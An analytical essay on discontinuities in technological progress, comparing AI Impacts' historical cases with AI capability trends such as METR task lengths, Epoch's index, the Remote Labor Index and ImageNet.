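Grace doubted that the spending caused the power of the bomb. About half of the project's cost went to enriching uranium by several methods at once, and other countries later developed nuclear weapons for much less. This suggests that the United States paid mainly to get the bomb sooner. Getting it a decade or two sooner makes the discontinuity slightly larger, but the difference is small compared with 7,000 years.

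Nuclear weapons probably made such a large jump in power for weight because they used a much stronger energy source and a weak version was difficult to make. This matters for Christiano's argument about AI that somebody always builds a slightly worse version of a powerful technology first. Nuclear weapons are an exception in power for weight, but they may not be one in cost, since the first bombs were no better on that metric than what came before.

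### The ten large robust events

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists ten events that caused a robust discontinuity of at least 100 years. The table gives the approximate size of each and adds the largest jumps in the two AI trends for comparison.

| Year | Event | Metric | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | 8,500 years |
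| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | 400 years |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 years |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 years |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | 132 years |
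| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power for weight | 7,000 years |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 years |
| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Superconducting temperature | 140 years |
| *2008* | *Deep Rybka 3 and faster computers* | *Chess rating* | *4 years* |
| *2012* | *AlexNet* | *ImageNet top-5 error* | *3 to 6 years* |

The smallest of the ten jumps, that of the George Washington Bridge, is more than twenty times the highest estimate for AlexNet. The combined figure of 10.7 years for all four versions of AlphaGo would also be far below all ten.

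Four of the ten events (the two telegraphs, the flight and the missile) concern speed across the Atlantic. In each case, a technology that already worked over shorter distances had to cross the ocean before the metric included it, so counting them as four separate examples exaggerates how many ways a large jump can happen. A metric for speed over any distance, or for crossing the English Channel, would have included the same technologies earlier and at lower speeds.

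Demand for an unusual product explains some of the other cases. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired a projectile about 25 miles high. It was inaccurate, fired a small payload and often needed a new barrel. Grace suggested that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time, but nobody wanted one until Germany decided to frighten the people of Paris. If so, the altitude record reflects a change in military aims more than an advance in technology.

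The George Washington Bridge combined strong demand with a new idea. Its main span was almost twice as long as the previous record. A crossing between New York City and New Jersey was unusually valuable, and the bridge's designer relied on a then-unconfirmed theory that the deck of a long suspension bridge needs less stiffening because its own weight keeps it steady. The deck could therefore be much thinner for its length than on other long bridges.

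Like nuclear weapons, the superconductor followed a discovery in basic physics. Physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later a related material reached more than 90 kelvin. The 1986 discovery was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend, and Grace did not judge that jump robust. The first material of this surprising new kind was therefore a modest improvement and a later one produced the large jump, whereas nuclear weapons had no such modest first step.

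Five more events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years: the warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956, metal pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009.

The size of a jump in years can vary greatly between two metrics even when the old and new records are the same in both. The Eiffel Tower was 300 metres tall, and the previous record holder, the Washington Monument, was 169 metres. AI Impacts calculated that the tower was a jump of roughly 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years in the height of the tallest freestanding structure still in existence.

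The difference comes from the prior rates of progress. Lincoln Cathedral set an all-time record of 160 metres in 1311, and no one built anything taller until 1884. Averaged over the period since 10,000 BC, the all-time record had risen by about 1.4 centimetres a year. But Lincoln's spire collapsed in the sixteenth century, which left a lower record for structures still standing. Builders beat that record several times from 1874, and by 1884 it was rising by 2.2 metres a year. AI Impacts considered only the 54-year discontinuity robust. That figure is also more useful for judging what people in 1889 could have expected, because it reflects the recent rate of progress.

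### Famous inventions that were not jumps

Some of the most celebrated inventions caused no notable discontinuity on the metrics that AI Impacts checked. Penicillin, for example, transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015, or in the number of cases between 1941 and 2008.

Deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely. An earlier drug, known as the "magic bullet", already worked. Grace concluded from a brief reading of the medical literature that penicillin was not much more effective than this drug for patients who took it, but was far less unpleasant. A metric that included the suffering and inconvenience of treatment might have improved more, but the data for one were not readily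 available. Even on that metric, treatment had already been improving rapidly, since doctors had recently been using mercury and deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

These figures cover only syphilis, which AI Impacts chose because it was an important use of penicillin. The drug also treats many other infections, so the figures would not show, for example, a sudden drop in deaths from infected wounds.

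Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear instead of through the muzzle, had a similar result. Their obvious advantage was a higher rate of fire, but other guns of the time already fired about as fast. AI Impacts did not rule out a discontinuity on another metric, such as a combination of rate of fire and other qualities.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of about 10 to 25 years of prior progress in the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, though the data were too sparse and noisy for a robust result. According to Grace, American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's machine and continued on much the same path afterwards. People kept using other ginning methods for at least sixty more years.

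Particle accelerators have progressed steadily, although the field depends on advanced physics. AI Impacts tracked particle energy, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which increases as a particle's speed approaches that of light. None had a discontinuity of more than ten years of prior progress. New physics can make large jumps possible, but research in basic physics does not necessarily produce them.

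Grace's impression was that an invention's fame was only loosely related to the size of its jump. Fame often comes from an invention's eventual effects, which may depend on years of further improvement and adoption. The discontinuity measures only how far the first record was ahead of the earlier trend.

### Features and performance

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by what they measure. A feature is a desirable trait that is not the main point of a technology, such as the size of a ship. A performance proxy roughly measures the main point, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day. A value proxy, such as the price of explosive power, also accounts for costs. The group separately distinguished metrics about usable products from technical metrics about basic physical quantities, such as the brightness of a light source.

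AI Impacts reported the following results. They include all discontinuities of at least ten years, whether or not they were robust.

| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance proxy | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
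| All others | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Product features had about fourteen times as many discontinuities per trend as product performance proxies. This supports the idea that progress is smoother on the metrics people care about most. Designers can also set an extreme record more easily for a single feature, because they can sacrifice other qualities. The builders of the Paris Gun gave up accuracy and payload for range, and Brunel gave up profitability for size.

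But the gap between 4.6 and 0.3 exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Of the 73 discontinuities in product features, 62 come from only three areas: the height of structures, the size of ships and speed across the Atlantic. Many are the same event counted more than once on closely related metrics. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser appears three times and the 1919 flight twice. There were also only six performance proxies, so one or two more jumps would have changed their average considerably.

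The selection of cases may also have contributed. Grace noted that features are relatively easy to measure, so researchers may be more likely to study them and to notice their jumps. The researchers found no discontinuities in the three value proxies, but good data were so hard to find that they could easily have missed some.

By these definitions, both AI metrics look like performance proxies. The main purpose of a chess program is to win games, which its Elo rating measures directly. Likewise, the purpose of the ImageNet contest was to label pictures correctly. It is less clear that ImageNet is a performance proxy for image recognition in general, because someone who wants a program to read medical scans may care little about how well it recognises breeds of dog.

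If both AI trends are among the six product performance proxies, they are part of the evidence that performance metrics progress smoothly, so they can't also be an independent test of that claim. Without them, the group has four trends and two discontinuities, or 0.5 per trend instead of 0.3.

Both AI metrics capture early progress, because even a weak chess program gets a rating and even an inaccurate image classifier gets an error rate. Neither has a threshold like the width of the Atlantic. A metric that counted only programs able to beat the world chess champion would have ignored decades of improvement and then gone from zero to one. That jump would be weak evidence that the programs had improved abruptly.

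The strength of the evidence that AI progress has accelerated also depends on the choice of metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of progress since 2023 and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three: an index that combines many tests, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, and a measure of mathematical ability. The fourth gives much weaker evidence of any change. On the first three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were associated with a one-off improvement as well as faster progress. Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate, since several curves fitted each metric well.

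## What ten years means in slow fields and fast ones

Progress in chess and image recognition looks smooth compared with progress in bridge building, where one bridge came 132 years early. This is partly because jumps are measured in years of prior progress. A year of progress is a far larger improvement in a field that doubles its performance every few months than in one that barely changes, so a record in the fast field has to beat its predecessor by far more to count as ten years early.

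### From years to improvement factors

For an exponential trend, the improvement that a number of years represents is:

improvement factor = 2^(years / doubling time)

By Grace's rounded figures, the power of explosives per unit of weight doubled about every 500 years before 1945. Ten years at that rate multiplies it by 2^(10/500), or 1.014, an improvement of 1.4 percent. A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 17 times in ten years, growing by a factor of 145,000. The table applies the formula to three older trends and to this faster one.

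| Metric | Doubling time | Ten years of progress | 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of explosives for their weight, before 1945 | 500 years | 1.4 percent | 15 percent |
| Tonnage of the largest warship, 1637 to 1855 | 162 years | 4.4 percent | 54 percent |
| Speed of the fastest Atlantic liner, 1841 to 1909 | 55 years | 13 percent | 3.5-fold |
| A quantity that doubles every seven months | 7 months | 145,000-fold | about 4 × 10^51-fold |

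On a linear trend, ten years of progress is a fixed amount, but that amount varies between fields. For chess programs before 2008, it was about 570 Elo points, enough for an expected score of 96 percent against the previous best program. Christiano estimated that Go programs gained 200 points a year, so ten years was 2,000 points, enough for an expected score of 99.999 percent.

The most famous jumps would look modest if their fields had been doubling every seven months. The next table gives the years of progress in three of them, before subtracting the time that passed, and the same figure recalculated at that faster pace.

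| Record | Improvement over the old record | Years at the field's own exponential pace | Years at one doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | about 2,250-fold | 5,600 | 6.5 |
| *Great Eastern* | 6-fold | 419 | 1.5 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 4-fold | 111 | 1.2 |

If explosives had already been improving fast enough, even the leap from chemical to nuclear would have equaled less than ten years of prior progress. Slow fields can therefore have many ten-year jumps and fast fields none, even if the technical leaps are equally large.

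Improvement factors are not neutral either, because they depend on which quantity the researcher chooses to measure. If the *Great Eastern* had had the same proportions as a warship, its sixfold gain in tonnage would have been only a 1.8-fold gain in length, since volume grows with the cube of length. Measuring in years of progress avoids this problem. Warships' length would have grown a third as fast as their tonnage in logarithmic terms, so the jump would be the same number of years by either measure.

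### How much warning the old trend gave

Years are also the right unit for judging how much warning people get. Suppose a government needs three years to write rules for a new technology and starts when the technology is three years away on the current trend. If the technology comes three years early, the rules will not be ready. Legislatures and construction crews don't work faster when a field moves faster, so this is true whether three years of progress means a 0.4 percent improvement, as it did for explosives, or a 35-fold improvement, as it does with a doubling every seven months.

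The ten-year threshold is harder to defend than the use of years as the unit. A one-year discontinuity can matter a lot in a field where forecasters expect large changes within two years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) revisits an argument that AI models might, by August 2025, manage software tasks that take a person eight hours. The best model at that point managed tasks of a little over two hours. At the long-run pace of progress, eight hours would have been only about a year ahead, but it would still have been a remarkable surprise.

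Readers need both the number of years and the improvement factor to know how much warning people lost and how far the technology moved. In explosives, ten years of progress amounted to a 1.4 percent improvement, which would hardly have required anyone to prepare.

### AI records since 2020

Three measures of general AI ability show how the method works in a fast field. Their publishers did not calculate discontinuities, so the sizes below come from applying AI Impacts' formula to the published results.

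| Metric | Length of trend | Suitable scale | Advance | Size | Could the metric show a ten-year jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task length | 7 years | Logarithm | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 6 months early | Not with the existing tasks |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | since 2023 | Index points | A year of Anthropic models, to October 2026 | about 12 months early | Only with a rise of at least 30 points |
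| Remote Labor Index | 13 months | Odds of success | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | at most 5 months early | Not in practice |

### METR's task lengths

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* then reports the task length at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. The underlying formula is:

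chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 percent task length, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The length measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, which is usually much less.

METR (2026) estimated that task lengths had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. The long-run figure is the better prior rate for a trend of this length, so the table uses it for three steps, although forecasters may have expected faster growth by 2026. The 2025 task lengths come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), and the 2026 ones from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

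| Step | Task length | Months of progress | Months elapsed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 to xAI's Grok 4 | 92 to 110 minutes | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 months late |
| Grok 4 to OpenAI's GPT-5 | 110 to 137 minutes | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 months early |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | about 5 to 12 hours | 8.2 | 2.5 | 5.7 months early |

The first two steps cancel out, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend that o3 had set. Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead of that trend. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best task length at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but wrote in March that this already felt much too conservative. At the faster pace since 2023, however, Opus 4.6 was only about three months early.

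The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR's 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which would make the model anywhere from two months late to 21 months early. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to separate the strongest models, and the human completion times for many of the long ones are guesses.

A much larger jump cannot have occurred earlier in the record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives an R² of 0.98 for METR's exponential line, meaning the line accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Given the release dates of the fifteen leading models from 2019 to 2025, this implies that a typical model was about three months ahead of or behind the line. No step between two of these models can have exceeded the progress the line predicts by more than about a year and a half's worth.

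METR could not have recorded a ten-year jump in early 2026. Starting from five hours, such a jump would have required a model that could complete, half the time, a single task that takes a person about 1,300 years of full-time work. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a measurement of 16 hours would have put Opus 4.6 only about eight months early. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

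### Whether each doubling is an equal step

METR uses an exponential trend because it fitted the records up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, and found that growth had stopped accelerating in June 2025. They claimed only that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

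Later records count heavily against that curve. A sigmoid of this kind is halfway to its ceiling when it stops accelerating. In June 2025 the best models managed tasks of roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling should have been about three and a half hours. Even the low end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is above five hours. The newer records do not rule out a more flexible model that Ge and colleagues also proposed, in which new breakthroughs could keep growth going.

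Another objection concerns task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and count as 21 months of progress at METR's long-run pace.

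If Fithian is right, a model could appear to jump ahead by more than a year just by crossing the range where doublings are easy. The increase from 5 hours to 12 is outside that range, and a logarithmic scale works well there. But the long-run pace includes the easy doublings, so using it probably overstates the prior rate of progress on hard tasks and understates the jump to Opus 4.6.

Errors in the human times matter less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the models' task lengths by 2.3. An error that changes every length by the same factor has no effect on a discontinuity, which depends only on ratios between records. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, and a 10 percent change would put Opus 4.6 about 5 to 6.5 months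 early. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger human workers, a bias that remains untested.

The choice of tasks could matter more than any of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's long-run pace, those gaps equal nearly three years of progress, far more than the jump to Opus 4.6.

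A constant gap would not change the size of any jump, but Naam also found that task lengths inside OpenAI grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months is too short to establish a separate prior rate, but the slower growth casts doubt on the assumption that a month of progress on METR's tasks is a month of progress on ordinary work.

### Epoch AI's capabilities index

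Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score. Like an Elo rating, this score has no physical unit, and the simplest assumption is that equal gains represent equal progress.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a record score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and four above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released both of its models after GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so it gained those four points in less than 16 months, or at least three points a year. At that pace, the two-point lead equals at most eight months of progress, and a ten-year jump would need at least 30 points.

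That lead may not be the index's largest step, so a longer period better indicates how large a step could be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. Twelve months at double speed put Anthropic's models about 12 months ahead of the old trend, with a range of 4 to 24 months. This gain accumulated over a year of releases, each of which was probably a smaller jump.

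Outsiders can check only part of the case for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Still, a year of progress would come close to a ten-year jump only if the estimate were wrong by a factor of five or more.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often evaluators judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

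Most of the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months reflects the existing trend rather than a discontinuity. If 21 percent was the previous record, we have only two earlier points for calculating the prior rate, as with AlexNet. The size of the last step, in years of prior progress, depends on when an agent first reached 21 percent. A later date would mean that earlier progress was slower, which would make Fable 5.2 appear further ahead.

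Even in the extreme case, where the 21 percent score came immediately before Fable 5.2, the jump is small. The model was 14 months early on the percentage scale. The odds of success are a more natural scale, because a percentage cannot keep rising by equal amounts. The odds rose from one success per 39 failures to one per 3.8, then to one per 1.4. The first improvement was tenfold and the second less than threefold, so Fable 5.2 was at most five months early on this scale.

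As with the raw ImageNet error, no result could have been ten years early on the percentage scale, because even a perfect score would have been less than five years ahead. A ten-year jump is possible in principle on the odds scale, but it would require the agent to fail at most about one project in 600 million, and nobody could find enough freelance projects to test that.

### GPT-3 and text prediction

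GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is a harder case because people disagreed about what to measure. Yudkowsky listed it with AlphaGo among the advances that had surprised believers in gradual progress. In the online discussion afterward, one participant looked for a jump in results on the Penn Treebank test, which measures how well a program predicts the next word in a standard collection of English text. On that test, GPT-3 was not a good example of a discontinuity.

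The usual score on this test is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected even faster progress on the test in 2019 than occurred. This is weak evidence about whether GPT-3 surprised them, because their error came mostly from a badly worded question.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that perplexity on the Penn Treebank is not a good metric for detecting discontinuities in language models. The way perplexity is calculated supports this objection, because it averages over all words and can hide a large gain on a few of them. Suppose one word in a thousand can be predicted only by working out a sum, and a new model gives the correct word a 90 percent probability in those cases, up from 1 percent. If nothing else changes, perplexity falls only from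 20 to about 19.9, even though the model has suddenly learned arithmetic.

The test therefore shows that GPT-3 was not a great leap in predicting ordinary text, but not whether it was one in abilities that people cared about more. METR's task lengths measure those abilities more closely. The series includes Davinci-002, which METR dates to May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. It was only the second model in the series, so there was no prior rate for calculating a discontinuity, but the limit of a year and a half from METR's later line applies to it too.

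One participant suggested a commercial metric instead, on which GPT-3 had no predecessor, since no earlier company seemed to have sold text completion by the word or word fragment.

### Achievements with no earlier value

AI Impacts excluded metrics that rise from zero, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because the previous rate of progress was zero, the first scooter counts as infinitely many years of progress. Every new product makes a jump like this, so we would learn nothing about how technologies advance by counting these jumps.

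AI's proofs of famous open problems in 2026 raise the same difficulty. A conjecture is either proved or not, and in the decades before, AI had proved no famous ones, so there is no earlier rate of progress for converting the first proof into years.

AI Impacts argued that an important first should also show up in some broader metric that people had already been improving. It could not imagine some new trait allowing general AI to transform the economy without a sudden change in, for example, the ability to turn resources into profit. The first atomic bomb fits this argument because it also set a record for explosive power by weight, a metric with a thousand years of earlier values.

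AI Impacts considered whether a technology might "start high" on a metric that matters. The examples that came to mind were unimportant, such as width in aeroplanes (the first was already 40 feet wide). The group thought this was no coincidence, because when a trait matters, people have usually been pursuing the same benefit by other means. It conceded that it might not have examined very broad metrics properly.

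Mathematics is a difficult test of this argument because a broader metric can be easy to find but still poor. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the size of sets that contain a needle pointing in every direction, for spaces of any dimension. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 1971 and the three-dimensional case in 2025.

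If the metric is the highest dimension in which the conjecture is settled, the prior rate is one dimension per 54 years. A proof for four dimensions in 2026 would have been 53 years early, and a proof for every dimension is infinitely early. But we can learn little about AI from the infinite figure, because a general mathematical argument often covers all the remaining cases at once, whether a person or an AI finds it.

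A better candidate is the rate at which mathematicians, with whatever tools they have, solve problems on a list drawn up in advance. This rate can also be measured for the period before AI, because people were already solving such problems. The list would need many problems of varying difficulty, so that progress could show before the most famous ones were solved. The Remote Labor Index works this way, in that each project is judged yes or no, but the share of successes across many projects can rise gradually.

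METR's task length could in principle cover proofs. A conjecture that would take an expert 50 years of full-time work would have a task length of 100,000 hours. At the long-run pace, a model that could solve problems of that length half the time would be about seven years of progress beyond Opus 4.6, whose task length is 12 hours. But nobody knows how long an unsolved problem would have taken a person, and one proof does not establish a 50 percent success rate. Estimating that rate would require a laboratory to publish its failed attempts as well as its successes.

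Strict pass marks can hide gradual progress. A count of chess programs able to beat the world champion, for example, would have stayed at zero while the programs improved. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the group expects of an employee, so a count of passing models would still be zero.

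## One-off jumps and lasting changes of pace

After a record that comes 20 years early, progress may return to its old rate, so the technology stays about 20 years ahead of its old schedule, or it may continue faster than before, so the lead keeps growing. The size of the discontinuity is the same either way, because it depends only on the new record and the ones before it.

### Jump and pace in numbers

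Suppose a metric's record rises by one unit every year for 50 years, from 50 to 100. The table compares four ways it might continue.

| Year | One unit a year, as before | Jump of 21 units, then one a year | Five units a year | Jump of 21 units, then five a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 51 | 101 | 121 | 105 | 121 |
| 55 | 105 | 125 | 125 | 141 |
| 60 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 166 |
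| 70 | 120 | 140 | 200 | 216 |
| Largest discontinuity | none | 20 years | 4 years | 20 years |

By year 55, the one-off jump and the faster pace have each brought the metric to 125, 20 years ahead of the old trend. By year 70, only the faster pace has brought it to 200, 80 years ahead, though no single record was more than four years early. A count of ten-year jumps would include the one-off jump but leave out the faster pace, which had the larger effect.

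If the pace rises to k times the prior rate and records come at regular intervals, each record is early by:

discontinuity = (k − 1) × years between records

This assumes a fixed prior rate. Under AI Impacts' rule, the later discontinuities would be even smaller. For any record to be ten years early, the pace must rise elevenfold if records come yearly, or 41-fold if they come every three months.

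Frequent releases therefore make a change of pace in AI very hard to detect by this method. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If that were twice the earlier pace and a new record came every three months, each record would be only three months early, however long the faster progress lasted.

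Jet cars brought a change like this to the land speed record in 1964. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump against a single trend line because drivers broke the record so often. The website Lynceans lists ten official and unofficial records between May 1963 and November 1965, the last at 601 miles per hour, 188 more than the record at the beginning of October 1964. If a single run had made that whole gain, it would have been about 32 years early even against the single trend line.

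### How often jumps and changes of pace came together

Grace took a quick look at this question in 2020. Of the 38 trends, 15 seemed to have at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace wrote that if the relationship is real, a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. But Grace cautioned that AI Impacts had not measured the changes carefully, and that the observation needed checking before anyone relied on it.

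At least 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity of at least ten years also had a sharp change of pace, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without such a discontinuity. But some of the 38 trends are closely related, such as the four for the heights of structures, so the 14 cases are probably not all independent.

AI Impacts reported these changes of pace in four of its trends.

| Metric | Rate before | Rate after | Change of pace | Largest jump at about that time |
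|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91-fold | 13 years |
| Superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14-fold | 140 years |
| Airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8-fold | 19 years |
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years | 2.4-fold | 180 years |

The smallest change of pace came with the largest jump, and the largest change came with the smallest jump. The spacing of the data explains much of this. The book figures are 100 years apart before 1500 and 50 years apart afterwards. By the formula above, a 2.4-fold change of pace makes a record 71 years early if the figures are 50 years apart, but only 1.4 years early if they are yearly. With a 50-year gap, even a 20 percent rise in pace produces a ten-year jump. Some of the coincidences Grace noticed may therefore follow from this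 arithmetic.

The change of pace in book production may be partly an artifact of the estimates, because the method changed at the same time. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, historians estimated the number of manuscripts from a surviving sample, with many corrections for gaps, but estimated printed books by multiplying the titles in library catalogues by a typical print run. A real change is still likely, because the causes of growth changed too. In the Middle Ages, the numbers of monasteries and universities and the growth of towns explained almost 60 percent of the variation in book production per person. After printing arrived, cheaper books gave more people a reason to learn to read, and larger sales made books cheaper still, a feedback loop that can keep growth fast long after the invention itself.

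The average of 5.7 kelvin a year for superconductors includes the jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists a record of 35 kelvin in 1986, followed by records of 93 and 105 kelvin in 1987. The record reached about 125 kelvin in 1988 and passed 130 in 1993. Most of the gain to 1993 came within two years, and the record rose by only one or two kelvin a year over the next five years. That was perhaps two to five times the old pace, well short of 14 times.

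The jump to 93 kelvin also raised the prior rate to about 1.2 kelvin a year, so AI Impacts counted the next material, which was 12 kelvin better, as only ten years early. At the old rate it would have been 29 years early.

The airspeed figure has a milder form of the same problem. AI Impacts seems to have measured the faster rate from the record just before the Fairey Delta 2, so the average includes that plane's gain of 310 miles per hour. Without that gain, the record rose by roughly 100 miles per hour a year until 1965, still about six times the old pace. The plane's record came 19 years early, and it therefore looks like both a jump and the start of a faster period.

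Two inventions in lighting separate the two effects better. The argon flash, which Manhattan Project scientists developed for high-speed photography, surrounds an explosive with argon gas that glows when the shock wave hits it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* puts it about 1,000 years ahead of trend in 1943, although Grace did not judge the jump robust. Light sources that glow from heat, as the argon flash does, have improved little since. The laser, first demonstrated in 1960, did not produce a jump of ten years or more, but over the next fifteen years the maximum intensity of light doubled every four months on average.

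This comparison slightly disadvantages the laser. After the argon flash, AI Impacts started a new trend from a 1936 lamp, so the first laser was measured against a very steep prior rate. Still, a forecaster who looked only for large jumps would have noted the argon flash and missed the laser, which led to decades of rapid progress.

How long a new pace must hold to count as a lasting change is a matter of judgement. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids that raised the height of the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5, with most of the increase coming within about a century. Builders then set no new record for nearly 4,000 years. The chess record of 2008 is a clearer one-off jump, because the best rating barely rose over the next five years and then returned to roughly its old pace of growth.

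### ImageNet after 2012

The ImageNet contest continued for five years after AlexNet, long enough to see whether the old pace returned. ImageNet's *ILSVRC2017 overview* charts the winner's error rate for every year, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives more exact figures for several years. The table applies AI Impacts' formula to each winner, using a single trend that starts in 2010 and is updated with each new record.

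| Year | Winning error | Raw error | Logarithm | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4 percent | 2.9 years early | 4.1 years early | 5.7 years early |
| 2013 | 12 percent | 0.3 years late | 0.2 years early | 0.8 years early |
| 2014 | 6.7 percent | on time | 1.0 years early | 3.1 years early |
| 2015 | 3.57 percent | 0.4 years late | 0.8 years early | 3.6 years early |
| 2016 | 3.0 percent | 0.9 years late | 0.6 years late | 0.1 years early |
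| 2017 | 2.25 percent | 0.8 years late | 0.2 years late | 1.2 years early |

No later winner was as far ahead of the prior trend as AlexNet on any scale, partly because AlexNet had raised the prior rate they were measured against. The yearly reductions in error are more informative. Error fell by 8.5 percent in 2011, by 36 percent with AlexNet, and by an average of 33 percent a year over the next five years.

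If AlexNet had been a one-off jump and the error rate had gone back to falling 8.5 percent a year, the winning error in 2017 would have been about 10.5 percent instead of 2.25 percent. Measured against the average pace of the five years after it, AlexNet was less than two months early. On the logarithmic scale, it looks almost entirely like the first year of a faster pace.

Results on the reciprocal scale suggest the same conclusion. The number of pictures classified per mistake rose by 0.33 between 2010 and 2011, by 2.2 with AlexNet, and by an average of 7.7 a year afterwards.

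On the raw scale, by contrast, AlexNet looks like a one-off jump, mostly because the error soon had little room left to fall. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011, by 9.4 in 2012, and then by an average of 2.8 a year, close to the old rate. That average includes drops of about 4.3 points a year until 2015, when the winner's error was 3.57 percent, already below the roughly 5 percent error of a trained person. After that, the error could fall by at most another 3.57 points in total.

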